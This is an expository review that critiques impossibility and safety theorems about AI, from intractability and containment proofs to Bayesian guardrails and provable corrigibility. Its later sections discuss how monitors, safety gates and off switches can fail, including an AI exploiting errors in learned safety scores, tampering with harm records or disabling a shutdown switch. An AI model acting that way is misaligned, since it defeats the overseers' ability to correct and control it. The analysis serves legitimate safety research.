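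Guerzhoy considers two readings of $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ is arbitrary, AI-by-Learning is misnamed, because it is just the general problem of learning a function from examples. If $\mathcal{D}$ describes people, the name is reasonable, but nobody has shown that Perfect-vs-Chance reduces to it. Human behaviour is also far from arbitrary. Records of chess games must follow the rules of chess, and pictures of natural scenes have a hierarchical structure, so an engineer can rule out many distributions before seeing any data.

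Ingenia's working conditions are therefore less generous than they look. Ingenia gets perfect data and can use any method, but the method has to work on data from any source, while a real engineer's method only has to work on data from people.

Guerzhoy also tests the proof by replacing human-level AI with the recognition of images in ImageNet. $\mathcal{D}$ then describes photographs and their labels, and $M$ is a method that learns to label them. Running $M$ on Perfect-vs-Chance as before leads to the same contradiction. If the proof were valid, nobody could feasibly train a program to label ImageNet photographs, but researchers had already done this in 2012.

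If the task were instead to learn whether an image's average intensity is above or below 128, on the usual scale from 0 for black to 255 for white, the proof would make that infeasible too. Intractability concerns what happens as $n$ grows, and these images can have any number of pixels, whereas ImageNet is a fixed collection. Yet a program can learn this task by averaging the pixels and working out the cut-off from labelled examples, and an image twice as large takes only about twice as long to average.

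The proof does establish a worst-case result. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, describes it as showing that, under standard complexity assumptions, systems like today's language models cannot learn some functions whose examples are easy to generate. In his earlier paper, he notes that unlearnable functions have been well known to exist since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

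This limitation affects learning theory more widely. A learning curve plots a learner's error against the number of examples it has seen. Bousquet, Hanneke, Moran and colleagues explain in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that the classical theory can bound only the worst of these curves over all possible distributions, because it makes no assumption about where the data come from. The curve for a particular distribution may be much better.

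### The case for the theorem

Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. As of October 2026, van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to that version, but their 2024 paper already contains some of the answers they might give.

The authors can say that they stated the strong requirement openly. Guerzhoy himself reports that their appendix asks for a method that learns "regardless of the distribution $\mathcal{D}$", and he agrees that the proof can go through on that definition. Every inference may then be valid, but the interpretation is still unjustified because it applies a result about a universal learner to an engineer who only wants to imitate people. The headline claim is unproven either way. Guerzhoy also credits the authors with writing their argument as a formal proof, which allowed him to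 find the flaw, whereas many sceptical arguments about AI are too loose to be checked this way.

They also have reasons to think that human behaviour is unusually hard to learn. A person can play chess, wonder why the opponent has stormed out of the room, and years later put the scene in a novel. People can in principle think infinitely many different thoughts, and with pen and paper they can carry out any computation. This makes human behaviour much more varied than ImageNet, and a future proof might use that variety. The authors bring up these abilities when they discuss how expressive Ingenia's programming language should be, but they don't use them in the reduction. They even remark that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition". That would be normal in a reduction, where the hard problem is often an odd one, but this proof needs such a connection.

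Van Rooij and colleagues also explain how their theorem could be true when AI systems seem to work so well. They argue that every real system comes from a fast training procedure, or from a slow one stopped early, so by the theorem it must fail to solve AI-by-Learning. They say it looks human-like because the tests are too easy, and that more rigorous tests reveal its mistakes. They cite studies in which this happened, including one that traced apparent leaps in ability to the researchers' choice of metric. But any immature technology would show failures like these whether or not the theorem was true, so they are only weak evidence for it.

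The authors write that existing AI systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard, which is to beat guessing by a small margin. Occasional mistakes are not enough to fail that standard. Language models predict the next word a person will write, out of tens of thousands of possible words, far better than chance. The authors also say that AI will be wrong in "exponentially many situations", which could well be true of a very good system. There are about $10^{30}$ different situations 100 bits long, so if all are equally likely, an AI that errs once in a million times is wrong in about $10^{24}$ of them. This AI would still easily meet the theorem's standard, because the formula measures how often the AI is right.

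The paper also applies the theorem to separate abilities, such as language, reasoning and perception, and argues that engineers can't get around it by building a mind in pieces. If engineers could feasibly build all the pieces and put them together, they would have a feasible way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out. The inference is valid, but it relies on the theorem being about human minds.

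A more modest argument in the paper still holds. People who call human-level AI inevitable need to show a procedure that is certain to find it in a realistic amount of time, and they haven't. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable. But something can be feasible without being inevitable, so this argument establishes much less than the theorem was supposed to.

### Barriers to a repair

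Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that machine learning can produce human-level AI. He thinks someone could conceivably reduce a hard problem to the version of AI-by-Learning that is really about people, but he sees several obstacles.

A repaired proof would need a precise definition of "human-like". You can't prove a mathematical theorem about human behaviour without a mathematical description of it, and nobody has one. The paper's formula is too permissive to fill this gap, because it counts a behaviour as human-like if a person might display it. A program that replies "Sorry, could you say that again?" to everything would beat random guessing by a wide margin without having learned anything, because people might say this in a great many conversations but would almost never say a random string of letters. The definition would have to be strict enough to exclude this program and exact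 enough to use in a reduction.

Another approach would be to find a human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms are very hard to work out from their inputs and outputs. In an extreme case, a person could encrypt messages with a one-time pad, combining each message with a secret list of random digits that is never used again. Nobody could learn to predict the encrypted messages without seeing the pad. But this is a trivial reason for a learner to fail and has little to do with human intelligence.

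Guerzhoy doubts that less artificial examples will be easy to find. People have limited working memory, so they usually write down the intermediate steps of a long calculation. If the training data include those steps, the algorithm may be much easier to learn. If someone deliberately leaves them out, the problem resembles the one-time pad. It's also unclear whether people carry out arbitrary algorithms at all. They may only use algorithms that are known or nearly known, and the training data could include computer code for many of these. Repairing the proof this way requires behaviour that is both hard to learn and interesting.

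Another difficulty is inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. The "no free lunch" theorems imply, roughly, that no method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, but a method can still be much better on the problems we have. Convolutional neural networks, for example, detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image, which suits photographs because a cat looks much the same in the left corner as in the right. A proof that covers every method has to cover methods whose biases happen to suit human behaviour.

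The extreme case is a method that ignores its data and prints a program that behaves like a person. The paper grants that such a program exists, so this method exists too, and it is very fast. It doesn't help an engineer who doesn't know what to print. But if $\mathcal{D}$ is one fixed distribution and $K$ is large enough to hold the program, the claim that no fast method exists is false. A repaired theorem would have to be about a family of distributions, perhaps one for every possible person or society, and its proof would have to show that the family contains hard cases. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never discover a good inductive bias for human-level AI, but says that, to his knowledge, nobody has proved this mathematically impossible.

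Guerzhoy's 2026 paper also argues, more speculatively, that assuming P ≠ NP may beg the question in this debate. Physical processes on Earth produced people, who have human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable unless P = NP, he argues, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He would rather doubt P ≠ NP. But there is a third possibility, because a problem can be intractable in general and still have easy instances, and evolution had to solve only one instance. Guerzhoy himself objects to the Ingenia theorem on the grounds that a worst-case result may not apply to the case we care about, and the same objection applies here.

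## Impossibility claims built on undecidability, incompleteness and counting

The Ingenia proof applied a theorem about every possible source of data to one source, human behaviour. Several better-known arguments about AI do something similar. They start from theorems that mathematicians proved decades ago, so the problem is usually in how they apply those theorems to AI.

These claims usually start from Turing's 1936 theorem that no program can correctly report, for every program P and every input, whether P stops on that input. If such a program existed, called Halts, you could write another called Contrary. Contrary reads the text of a program P and uses Halts to check whether P stops when given its own text. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs for ever, and if the answer is no, it stops. Suppose Contrary is given its own text. If it stops, Halts has reported that it doesn't, and if it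 runs for ever, Halts has reported that it stops. Halts is wrong either way, so it can't exist. Mathematicians use the term diagonalisation for this method of building something that differs from every candidate in at least one place.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks. By Rice's theorem, no checker can determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

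The proof generalises the reduction for deleted files. When the simulation of P ends, the new program starts to behave like some program that has the property, for example one that answers "hello" to every input, instead of deleting a file. If P never stops, the new program stays silent for ever. This construction works for any property that a permanently silent program lacks. If the silent program has the property, the proof applies the construction to the opposite property.

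Being aligned with human intentions looks like a property of this kind, so no checker can determine for every program whether it is aligned. But a checker may still work for every program in some useful class. It can also determine whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps.

Rice's theorem also needs programs that might run for ever. A language model with a limit on the length of its input and its reply always stops, so in principle you could try every input. With 50,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words) and inputs of 1,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4699}$ possible inputs. Nobody will ever try them all, because it would take too much computation, but an argument based on the amount of computation needs a different theorem.

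### The containment theorem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied Turing's theorem to the containment of a superintelligence in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), published in a journal in 2021. According to Haider's account in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, the proof assumes that the AI's program includes an operation called HarmHumans(), which takes a finite time. The proof uses the same reduction as for deleted files, with HarmHumans() in place of the deletion, so a perfect detector of harm would solve the halting problem.

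Developers need to contain only the program they have built, and a proof that no checker works for every program doesn't show that none works for that one. For a single program with a single input, a one-line checker that always prints the right verdict, "harmful" or "harmless", is correct, though you may not know which word to choose. Alfonseca and colleagues validly extend the result to a single AI by assuming that a superintelligence contains a universal machine, which can run any program if given the right input, and that its input may be as complex as the state of the world. Under these assumptions, no checker can be right about that AI on every input.

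The same argument applies to laptops. A laptop with unlimited memory is a universal machine, so nobody can predict for every input whether it will do something forbidden. Yet web browsers run strangers' code without predicting what it will do, by giving it no access to your files. Attackers sometimes get around this through bugs in the browser, but Turing's theorem doesn't guarantee that there will always be another bug.

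The containment proof needs a further lemma, that containing a program requires predicting it. Alfonseca and colleagues state it in their abstract as the claim that strict containment requires simulating the program. Their own model suggests otherwise. If harm always comes from a recognisable operation, a guard can run the AI one instruction at a time and cut the power whenever the next instruction is HarmHumans(). This prevents all harm without the guard having to predict whether the program would have caused any.

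This wouldn't work on a real AI, because harmful actions aren't labelled as harmful. An email that persuades an engineer to make a disastrous decision looks like any other email. This difficulty is serious and may well be the main one, but the proof doesn't address it.

Haider defines complete control as full prediction plus obedience to safety requirements in every possible scenario, accepts the theorem, and concludes that such control is unattainable. The paper then recommends methods with a small but non-zero error rate. This is sensible advice, but the theorem doesn't cover such methods because it concerns only checkers that are never wrong.

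### A checker that may refuse

A checker can also avoid errors by refusing to answer. If it approves only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, it may never approve a harmful one, and Turing's theorem does not rule out such a checker. Linux already does this with some small programs that users load into its core. A verifier accepts them only if it can establish that they finish and stay within their own memory, and it rejects some harmless ones.

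Melo and colleagues (2025) develop this reply in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They cite Rice's theorem and agree that nobody can test an arbitrary AI for alignment after the fact. They propose instead to build AI systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, and to require that every system halt after finitely many steps.

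The requirement to halt helps less than the title suggests. The earlier program, which searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and misbehaves if it finds one, could be changed to test only a single even number sent by a user. It would then always stop, but nobody knows whether some number would make it misbehave. Halting does let you simulate any single run and check the result before the AI acts, assuming that the simulation is faithful and you can recognise a bad result.

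The proposal therefore depends more on the set of aligned operations and on a lemma that combining aligned operations gives an aligned system. The lemma isn't true in general, and the two components that together leaked a password are a counterexample. A builder would have to prove it for the particular operations and ways of combining them.

People who defend the impossibility results can rightly reply that refusal has a drawback. A checker that never approves an unsafe program must refuse infinitely many safe ones. Suppose it refused only finitely many. You could add those to its list of approved programs, and it would then approve every safe program and still no unsafe ones. If you simulated an unsafe program for long enough, you would eventually see that it was unsafe. Running the checker and the simulation side by side would therefore always give you an answer, which would solve the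 halting problem, and that is impossible. Pérez-Acle's theorems about finite rulebooks are closely related.

But the argument doesn't establish which programs the checker refuses. They may be contrived ones that nobody wants, or they may include every AI capable enough to be worth building. Defenders of the argument suspect the second, and add that a company that abides by the refusals may lose to one that doesn't. Both worries are plausible, but they are claims about engineering and economics, and people would have to build verifiable systems and see how good they are to settle them.

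### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem concerns formal systems, which derive statements from axioms by fixed rules. Let F be a formal system that can do basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction. Gödel constructed a statement G about whole numbers that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which amounts to the negation of G, and F would be inconsistent. So F doesn't prove G, which means that G is true.

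The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that no machine can be equivalent to a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose a machine working by the rules of a formal system F could prove everything a human mathematician can. The mathematician could study F and see that its Gödel statement G is true. The machine can't prove G, so it isn't equivalent to the mathematician.

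The claim that the mathematician can "see" that G is true depends on an unproven lemma. G is true only if F is consistent, and F is by hypothesis a complete description of the mathematician's own reasoning, so the mathematician must know that this reasoning is consistent. Hilary Putnam had already made this objection in *Minds and Machines* (1960). A mathematician can prove only "if F is consistent, then G", and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, either of them would have to establish that F is consistent, which would be very hard for rules as complicated as those of a human brain. Being confident that F is consistent isn't enough. Gottlob Frege was confident in the axioms he had chosen for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 showing that they led to a contradiction.

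Penrose replies that mistakes like Frege's are correctable. His argument is about what mathematicians would accept as unassailable after careful reflection, and he finds it absurd that methods they hold to be unassailable might prove that 1 = 2. In *Shadows of the Mind* he gives a second argument, which doesn't require the mathematician to examine F. Suppose that I am F. I trust my own methods, so F is sound (everything it proves is true), and so is F′, the system formed by adding "I am F" to F. I can therefore see that the Gödel statement of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that statement, even though F′ contains everything I can prove on the supposition that I am F, so I am not F.

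David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, faulted the assumption that we know our own beliefs are sound. A simplified version of his point uses the sentence "I do not unassailably believe this sentence." If I did unassailably believe it, it would be false, and my beliefs would be unsound. So if I know that my beliefs are sound, I can conclude that I don't unassailably believe it. But that is what the sentence says, so I have proved it from things I know and do unassailably believe it, which is a contradiction. If the assumption that we know we are sound leads to a contradiction even without assuming that we are machines, Penrose can't use a contradiction to show that we aren't machines. Penrose answered his critics in *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow* (1996) and did not give up the argument.

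Peter Koellner examined both arguments in two 2018 papers by stating exact axioms for truth, for what a formal system proves and for what an idealised human can know. Gödel had drawn a more cautious conclusion, that either no machine can match the mind or there are mathematical truths that humans can never establish. Koellner found that Gödel's conclusion follows from the axioms, but that the claim Lucas and Penrose wanted to prove, that no machine can match the mind, does not.

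Haider argues from Löb's theorem that no containment of AI can be foolproof. The theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness. Haider considers an AI that acts only when it can prove the consequences are good, and that wants to build a more powerful successor. This AI can't prove that everything the successor proves will be true. But the limit applies to proofs that all of a system's reasoning is sound. The proof that the heater never takes the room to 26 degrees didn't require a proof that all arithmetic is sound, and a successor might come with a similarly narrow proof.

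### A truth chosen to defeat the models

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu and colleagues (2024) use diagonalisation to argue that every language model must hallucinate. They treat a model as a program that always gives some answer, and the truth as a function $f$ that assigns the correct answer to each question. They define a hallucination as any answer that differs from the one $f$ assigns.

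Put the models in a list $h_1, h_2, h_3, \dots$ and the questions in a list $s_1, s_2, s_3, \dots$. Then define the correct answer to each question by

$$f(s_i) = \text{some answer that none of } h_1, \dots, h_i \text{ gives to } s_i.$$

The first model on the list is wrong on every question, the second is wrong from the second question onwards, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong infinitely often. More training doesn't help, because the list can include each model at every stage of its training.

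The proof is correct, but its $f$ is defined by looking up what the models answer and choosing something else. The capital of France was not chosen this way. What follows is that for every list of models there is some truth they get wrong, whereas the title suggests that every model gets our truth wrong. The construction even supplies a model that never hallucinates about $f$, namely the program that computes $f$. (It can't have been on the list.)

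The stronger claim holds for some real questions. No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it stops, so a model that answers every such question will sometimes be wrong. A person would then want the model to say "I don't know", but this definition counts that answer as a hallucination too, because it differs from $f$.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) responds by considering how probable errors are. However users choose their questions, nearly all the probability falls on a finite number of them. If, say, 99.9% of questions are shorter than 10,000 characters, a model that gets those right has an error rate of at most 0.1%, even if it is wrong about infinitely many longer ones. The paper proves that the error rate can go as low as you like with enough good training data, and concludes that diagonal arguments can't explain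 the hallucinations people see in practice. The amount of data needed might be vast, so the theorem doesn't show that a reliable model would be affordable.

### Counting safe policies

*The Alignment Trap* uses a counting argument. Yao calls any rule that turns inputs into outputs a policy. With $m$ yes-or-no inputs there are $2^m$ possible situations, so there are $2^{2^m}$ policies that answer yes or no in each situation. For $m = 3$, that makes 8 situations and 256 policies. If exactly one policy is safe, the safe fraction is 1 in 256 for $m = 3$, 1 in 65,536 for $m = 4$, and about 1 in $10^{308}$ for $m = 10$.

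The proof assumes that only one policy is safe, introducing this with the words "Let's assume". Suppose instead that only one of the 8 situations is dangerous, and that either answer is fine in the other seven. Then 128 of the 256 policies are safe. In general, the safe fraction is $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the number of situations with only one safe answer. The paper's two versions handle this assumption differently. The one dated 9 June 2025, which claims a "fundamental logical contradiction" in alignment, states it in the theorem. The other presents the results as complexity barriers, and its abstract gives $2^{-2^m}$ as an upper limit on the safe fraction. A second safe policy would exceed that limit.

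Yao also first defines $m$ as the number of training examples that a system can fit with any pattern of answers, but then uses it in the count as the number of bits in an input. Under the first definition, there are only $2^m$ ways to answer $m$ examples, so for $m = 10$ the fraction would be 1 in 1,024.

Even if we grant all of this, the tiny fraction of safe policies matters only if training picks a policy at random, and nothing in the proof concerns training. In the miniature case, each labelled example rules out half of the remaining policies, so eight examples reduce the 256 policies to the safe one. Similarly, a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers must compute the one correct function out of $2^{589{,}824}$, and engineers produce such circuits by the billion. Yao's own example of the unique safe policy, which always outputs 0, is about the easiest program to write.

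The worry behind the count is reasonable. Nobody can supply $2^{100}$ examples for 100-bit inputs, so the system has to guess in situations it has never seen. How well it guesses depends on its inductive bias, as with the Ingenia theorem, and a count of all possible policies doesn't measure that bias.

### Zero volume

Yao's separate argument about training begins with a theorem that robustly safe settings of a ReLU network have "measure zero", meaning they take up no volume among all possible settings, just as a line takes up no area in a plane.

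A network with a single ReLU unit refutes this. It receives a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and outputs $wx + b$, or 0 if that is negative. An output above 10 counts as harmful. If $w$ and $b$ are both between 0 and 1, the output never exceeds 2, and $x$ would have to exceed 9 to make it harmful. These safe values of $w$ and $b$ fill a square of area 1.

The proof defines a safety margin and observes that it varies continuously with the network's settings, but then claims that an arbitrarily small change of settings can take the margin from above the required level to below it. Continuity rules this out, because a network that is comfortably safe stays safe under small enough changes. If any such network exists, there is therefore a whole region of them. Yao's own simulation fits this better than it fits the theorem. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) met the safety threshold, but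 random sampling should have found none if the safe policies had measure zero, as the theorem claims.

A further theorem is supposed to extend the impossibility from perfect safety to systems with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$, for every positive $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon = 1$, this covers every policy, since no error rate exceeds 100%, so the theorem implies that the set of all policies has no volume. The mistake is in the proof, which treats the policies that meet a loose standard as a subset of those that meet a strict one, when the reverse is true. Yao mentions an ongoing check of the core theorems in Lean, a proof assistant that would reject this step.

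Yao concludes that a typical training path never reaches the safe set. Zero volume isn't enough to show this, because a line dividing a plane has zero area, yet any path from one side to the other must cross it. Yao therefore adds an axiom that the safe set is thinner than that, like a point in a plane, and another that training paths starting outside the safe set almost never enter it. The second axiom is nearly the same as the conclusion. It's also doubtful, because training doesn't move at random. The function $x^2 + y^2$ has its minimum at a single point, which a random path would miss, but a path that always goes downhill gets as close to that point as you like.

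Yao's theorem about verification has a sounder proof. It takes a logical formula in $m$ yes-or-no variables and builds a policy that acts safely exactly when the formula is true. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true in all $2^m$ cases, and determining that is coNP-complete, roughly as hard as the travelling salesman problem. The proof correctly reduces this known hard problem to verifying safety, rather than the reverse. The result concerns the worst case when verifying arbitrary policies.

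The proof also covers verifiers that tolerate an error rate below $2^{-m}$. Yao writes that the tolerances used in aviation or medicine, such as $10^{-9}$, fall inside this hard region for any sufficiently complex system. But $2^{-m}$ shrinks as $m$ grows, and it is above $10^{-9}$ only when $m$ is 29 or less, which leaves at most 537 million inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all. For larger systems, the theorem doesn't cover a tolerance of $10^{-9}$, and about three billion random tests without a failure would be good evidence that a system meets it.

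Random tests would give little assurance against an intelligent adversary, and Yao argues that a capable misaligned AI is one because it will search for the rare cases where the rules fail. That is a good reason to consider worst-case inputs, but the hardness result is about worst-case policies, and developers choose which policy they build.

### Safety classifiers for self-improving systems

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) is about an AI that keeps proposing changes to its own parameters and a gate that accepts or rejects each one. Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts the $n$th change if it is unsafe, and $\text{TPR}_n$ (the true positive rate) the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens wants the sum of the $\delta_n$ to be finite, which keeps the total risk bounded, and the sum of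 the $\text{TPR}_n$ to be infinite, so that improvement never stops.

The theorem is that a gate which classifies changes can't achieve both if $\delta_n$ shrinks like a power of $n$. It comes from a standard inequality,

$$\text{TPR}_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1 and $C$ depends on how different the safe and unsafe changes look to the gate. In one of the paper's cases $\beta$ is 2/3 and $C$ works out at about 2.7. If $\delta_n = 1/n^2$, then $\text{TPR}_n$ is at most $2.7/n^{4/3}$, and these limits add up to less than 10. The gate can expect to accept fewer than ten improvements, ever.

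Scrivens acknowledges that the inequality is not new, that the proof is short, and that a classifier may satisfy both conditions if the risk shrinks more slowly, for example like $1/(n \ln^2 n)$. For that case, Scrivens gives a bound that covers a finite number of steps. Over a million proposals with a total risk budget of 1, the best classifier accepts about 87 improvements, compared with about 500,000 for a gate that verifies changes. The figure of 87 assumes bell-shaped distributions whose centres are one standard deviation apart.

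All of this assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, meaning that any region a safe change has a positive probability of falling into also has a positive probability of containing an unsafe one. The assumption is false for a gate that sees every parameter, because each change is either safe or unsafe, so the set of all safe changes is a region with no unsafe ones in it. It can be true only for a gate that sees a summary in which the two kinds are mixed. Scrivens says that this mixing is unavoidable and refers to an appendix for the full geometric argument, but the appendix contains only other results.

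The paper's own alternative, Scrivens's "ball verifier", is a counterexample. It starts from settings already known to be safe and accepts any change that stays within a distance $r$ of them. If the settings start with a safety margin $m$, and moving them by one unit can reduce the margin by at most $L$, then $r = m/L$ guarantees safety. This gate reduces each change to its distance and compares that with a threshold, which makes it a classifier by the paper's definition. It never accepts an unsafe change, because none lies within $r$, and it accepts many safe ones. So the theorem separates gates whose measurements mix safe and unsafe changes everywhere from gates with at least one known region free of unsafe changes, rather than separating classification from verification.

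Scrivens lists perfectly separable changes as an exception to the theorem, but a gate only needs one region of safe changes that it can recognise. The companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), reports that 18 classifier configurations failed. This is some evidence that useful measurements are hard to find, but showing that none exist would take a proof.

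The ball verifier's guarantee holds only if the value of $L$ is correct, which is also unproven. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Scrivens defines "safe" as predicting text no more than twice as badly as before, by a standard measure. Scrivens estimated $L$ from 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five as a precaution, which gave 0.168. Dividing the margin of 16.31 by this value gives 97, so every change within that distance should be safe. Scrivens caps the radius at 2.53, and all 50 changes tested inside it were safe. But 8 of the 100 tested outside it were unsafe, and Scrivens reports only that their distances were more than one and a half times the radius, or about 3.8. Unless all eight were more than 97 away, the estimate of $L$ was too low.

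## Safety theorems whose assumptions do most of the work

Several better-known safety theorems resemble Scrivens's ball verifier. The deduction is mostly sound, and nearly all of the difficulty is in a hypothesis. The hypotheses of theorems that people cite to show that AI is dangerous need checking too.

### A Bayesian bound on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks any AI action that is too likely to cause harm. Nobody knows the true probability of harm, so the guardrail uses many theories of how the world works. Each theory starts with a prior probability. Observations raise the probability of theories that predicted them well and lower that of the others. The updated figure is the theory's posterior probability.

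The guardrail uses the highest prediction of harm among the theories that are still plausible. It doesn't average their predictions, because the true theory may be in the minority, and it excludes implausible theories because some conceivable theory will always predict a disaster. The proof therefore has to show that the true theory stays among the plausible ones.

Let $p_t$ be the posterior of the true theory after $t$ observations, and let $W_t = 1/p_t$. Suppose the true theory gives the next observation $z$ a probability of $q(z)$, while the average of all the theories, weighted by their posteriors, gives it $m(z)$. Bayes' rule multiplies $p_t$ by $q(z)/m(z)$, so it multiplies $W_t$ by $m(z)/q(z)$. Since $z$ really does occur with probability $q(z)$, the expected value of the next $W$ is

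$$\sum_z q(z)\,W_t\,\frac{m(z)}{q(z)} = W_t \sum_z m(z) \le W_t,$$

where the sums cover every $z$ that can occur. On average, then, $W_t$ never rises.

Ville's inequality says that a positive quantity of this kind has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. If you take one euro into a casino where no game favours you and you can't borrow, your chance of ever holding 100 euros is at most 1%. For $W_t$ to grow by a factor of $1/\delta$, the posterior has to fall to $\delta$ times the prior. So with probability at least $1-\delta$,

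$$p_t \ge \delta\,p_0 \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Suppose a theory's prior probability halves with each bit needed to write it down, and the true theory takes 20 bits. Its prior is then $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. For 99% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.01 and the floor is about $9.5 \times 10^{-9}$.

The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one that holds at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is just below the floor, then with 99% probability the true theory stays in the set, so the highest harm probability in the set is at least the true one. But the set can be enormous. If the leading theory has half of the posterior, the other half could be spread over about 52 million theories, any of which can block an action. A 1,000-bit theory, still very short for a theory of the world, has a floor of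 about $10^{-303}$.

You also have to choose $\alpha$ without knowing the true theory's prior, because you don't know which theory is true. For independent observations from an unchanging source, Bengio and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't need $\alpha$. It holds after some number of observations, but the theorem doesn't give the number.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a toy problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of ten levers and dies in an explosion if a payout is too large. There were 1,024 equally likely settings of the payouts, so 99% confidence requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00001. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. The agent died often when $\alpha$ was close to 1, because the guardrail rejected few actions. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories,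 which is the method the theorem was meant to improve on.

All of this assumes that the true theory is on the list. If it isn't, its prior is zero, the floor is zero, and the inequality is true but useless. More data can then make the guardrail underestimate the risk. Suppose a machine causes harm 60% of the time, and the guardrail has only two theories, equally likely at first, which put the figure at 50% and 90%. The 50% theory is closer to the truth, so its probability tends to rise as data accumulate. After about 64 observations, the 90% theory's probability will typically have fallen below even $9.5 \times 10^{-9}$, and the guardrail then reports a risk of 50%.

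The paper acknowledges that its bounds require the true theory to have a positive prior. Its six open problems include how to avoid requiring a single theory that gets everything right, and what happens when a neural network only approximates the posteriors, since the agent may learn to find the network's mistakes.

They also discuss a theory that predicts when people will record harm, rather than when harm occurs. As long as the records are accurate, no observation can distinguish it from the true theory. If someone tampers with the records, the data will favour the theory that predicts records. They suggest treating tampering itself as harm, so that the guardrail tries to prevent the first instance of it.

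### Provable corrigibility

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an assistant five separate scores, or "heads". They are deference to people ($U_1$), keeping the off switch available ($U_2$), truthfulness ($U_3$), avoiding irreversible effects ($U_4$), and usefulness at the task ($U_5$). The assistant maximises

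$$\alpha_1U_1 + \alpha_2U_2 + \alpha_3U_3 + \alpha_4U_4 + \alpha_5U_5,$$

with weights in strictly decreasing order and minimum gaps between them.

Theorem 1 covers a single round, in which the assistant can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. It states that the best policy always waits, keeps the switch available, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects, and only then pursues the task. The proof is a comparison of sizes. Waiting scores +1 for deference and the other moves score −1, so failing to wait costs $2\alpha_1$. If the task is worth at most $B$ either way, the gaps guarantee that

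$$2\alpha_1 > 2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5,$$

so nothing the assistant could gain on the other heads is worth it.

The weight $\alpha_2$ is missing from this inequality because Nayebi's definitions make $U_2$ equal to 0 whatever the assistant does. Nayebi counts a state as "off" if it can result from waiting and being told OFF, and counts the switch as working if waiting and being told OFF leads to an "off" state, so the switch always works by definition. Even if the assistant had cut the wire and would carry on running after the OFF command, the state in which it carries on running would count as "off". The part of Theorem 1 about keeping the switch available is therefore vacuously true.

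This matters little in a single round, because the only move that disables the switch is acting without approval, which the deference head already penalises. Over many rounds, a person might approve an action without realising that it will cut the wire. One fix would be to define "off" independently, for example as having no power, and add a term for $\alpha_2$ to the inequality.

Theorem 3 extends the result to $T$ rounds and to heads that the assistant has learned imperfectly. It bounds the probability that the assistant ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible:

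$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \varepsilon_\gamma\,C_\Delta\left(1 + \gamma^{-1} + \gamma^{-2} + \dots + \gamma^{-(T-1)}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon_\gamma$ combines the errors in learning and planning, and $C_\Delta$ is larger when the safety margins are smaller. The discount factor is $\gamma$, which means a reward one round later counts $\gamma$ times as much. Developers often use values like 0.99.

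The theorem requires each margin to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the first four weights plus $B\alpha_5$. The third margin is at most $\alpha_4$, but the ordering and gaps make $B_{\max}$ more than 4.5 times $\alpha_4$. So $\gamma$ must be below 0.1, which means the assistant must weight a reward three rounds away less than a thousandth as much as one now. For ten rounds, the sum in brackets is then over 1.1 billion, and the bound falls below 100% only if $\varepsilon_\gamma$ is less than about a billionth of $\alpha_4$. Widening the gaps between the weights as $\gamma$ approaches 1, as Nayebi suggests, can't help because the third margin still can't exceed $\alpha_4$.

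The theorem's guarantee of a net benefit to people is even weaker. It applies only if every safe history has at least the maximum possible task utility, and in that case the formula allows no error.

Even with better constants, someone would have to know the learning error. The abstract describes it as a mean-squared error, an average that you can estimate from test data, but the theorem assumes a limit on the error in every possible history. If the truthfulness head scores a lie as true in one history in a million and is otherwise perfect, its mean-squared error is 0.000004, but its largest error is 2, the maximum possible. An assistant that maximises the learned score has an incentive to find such histories.

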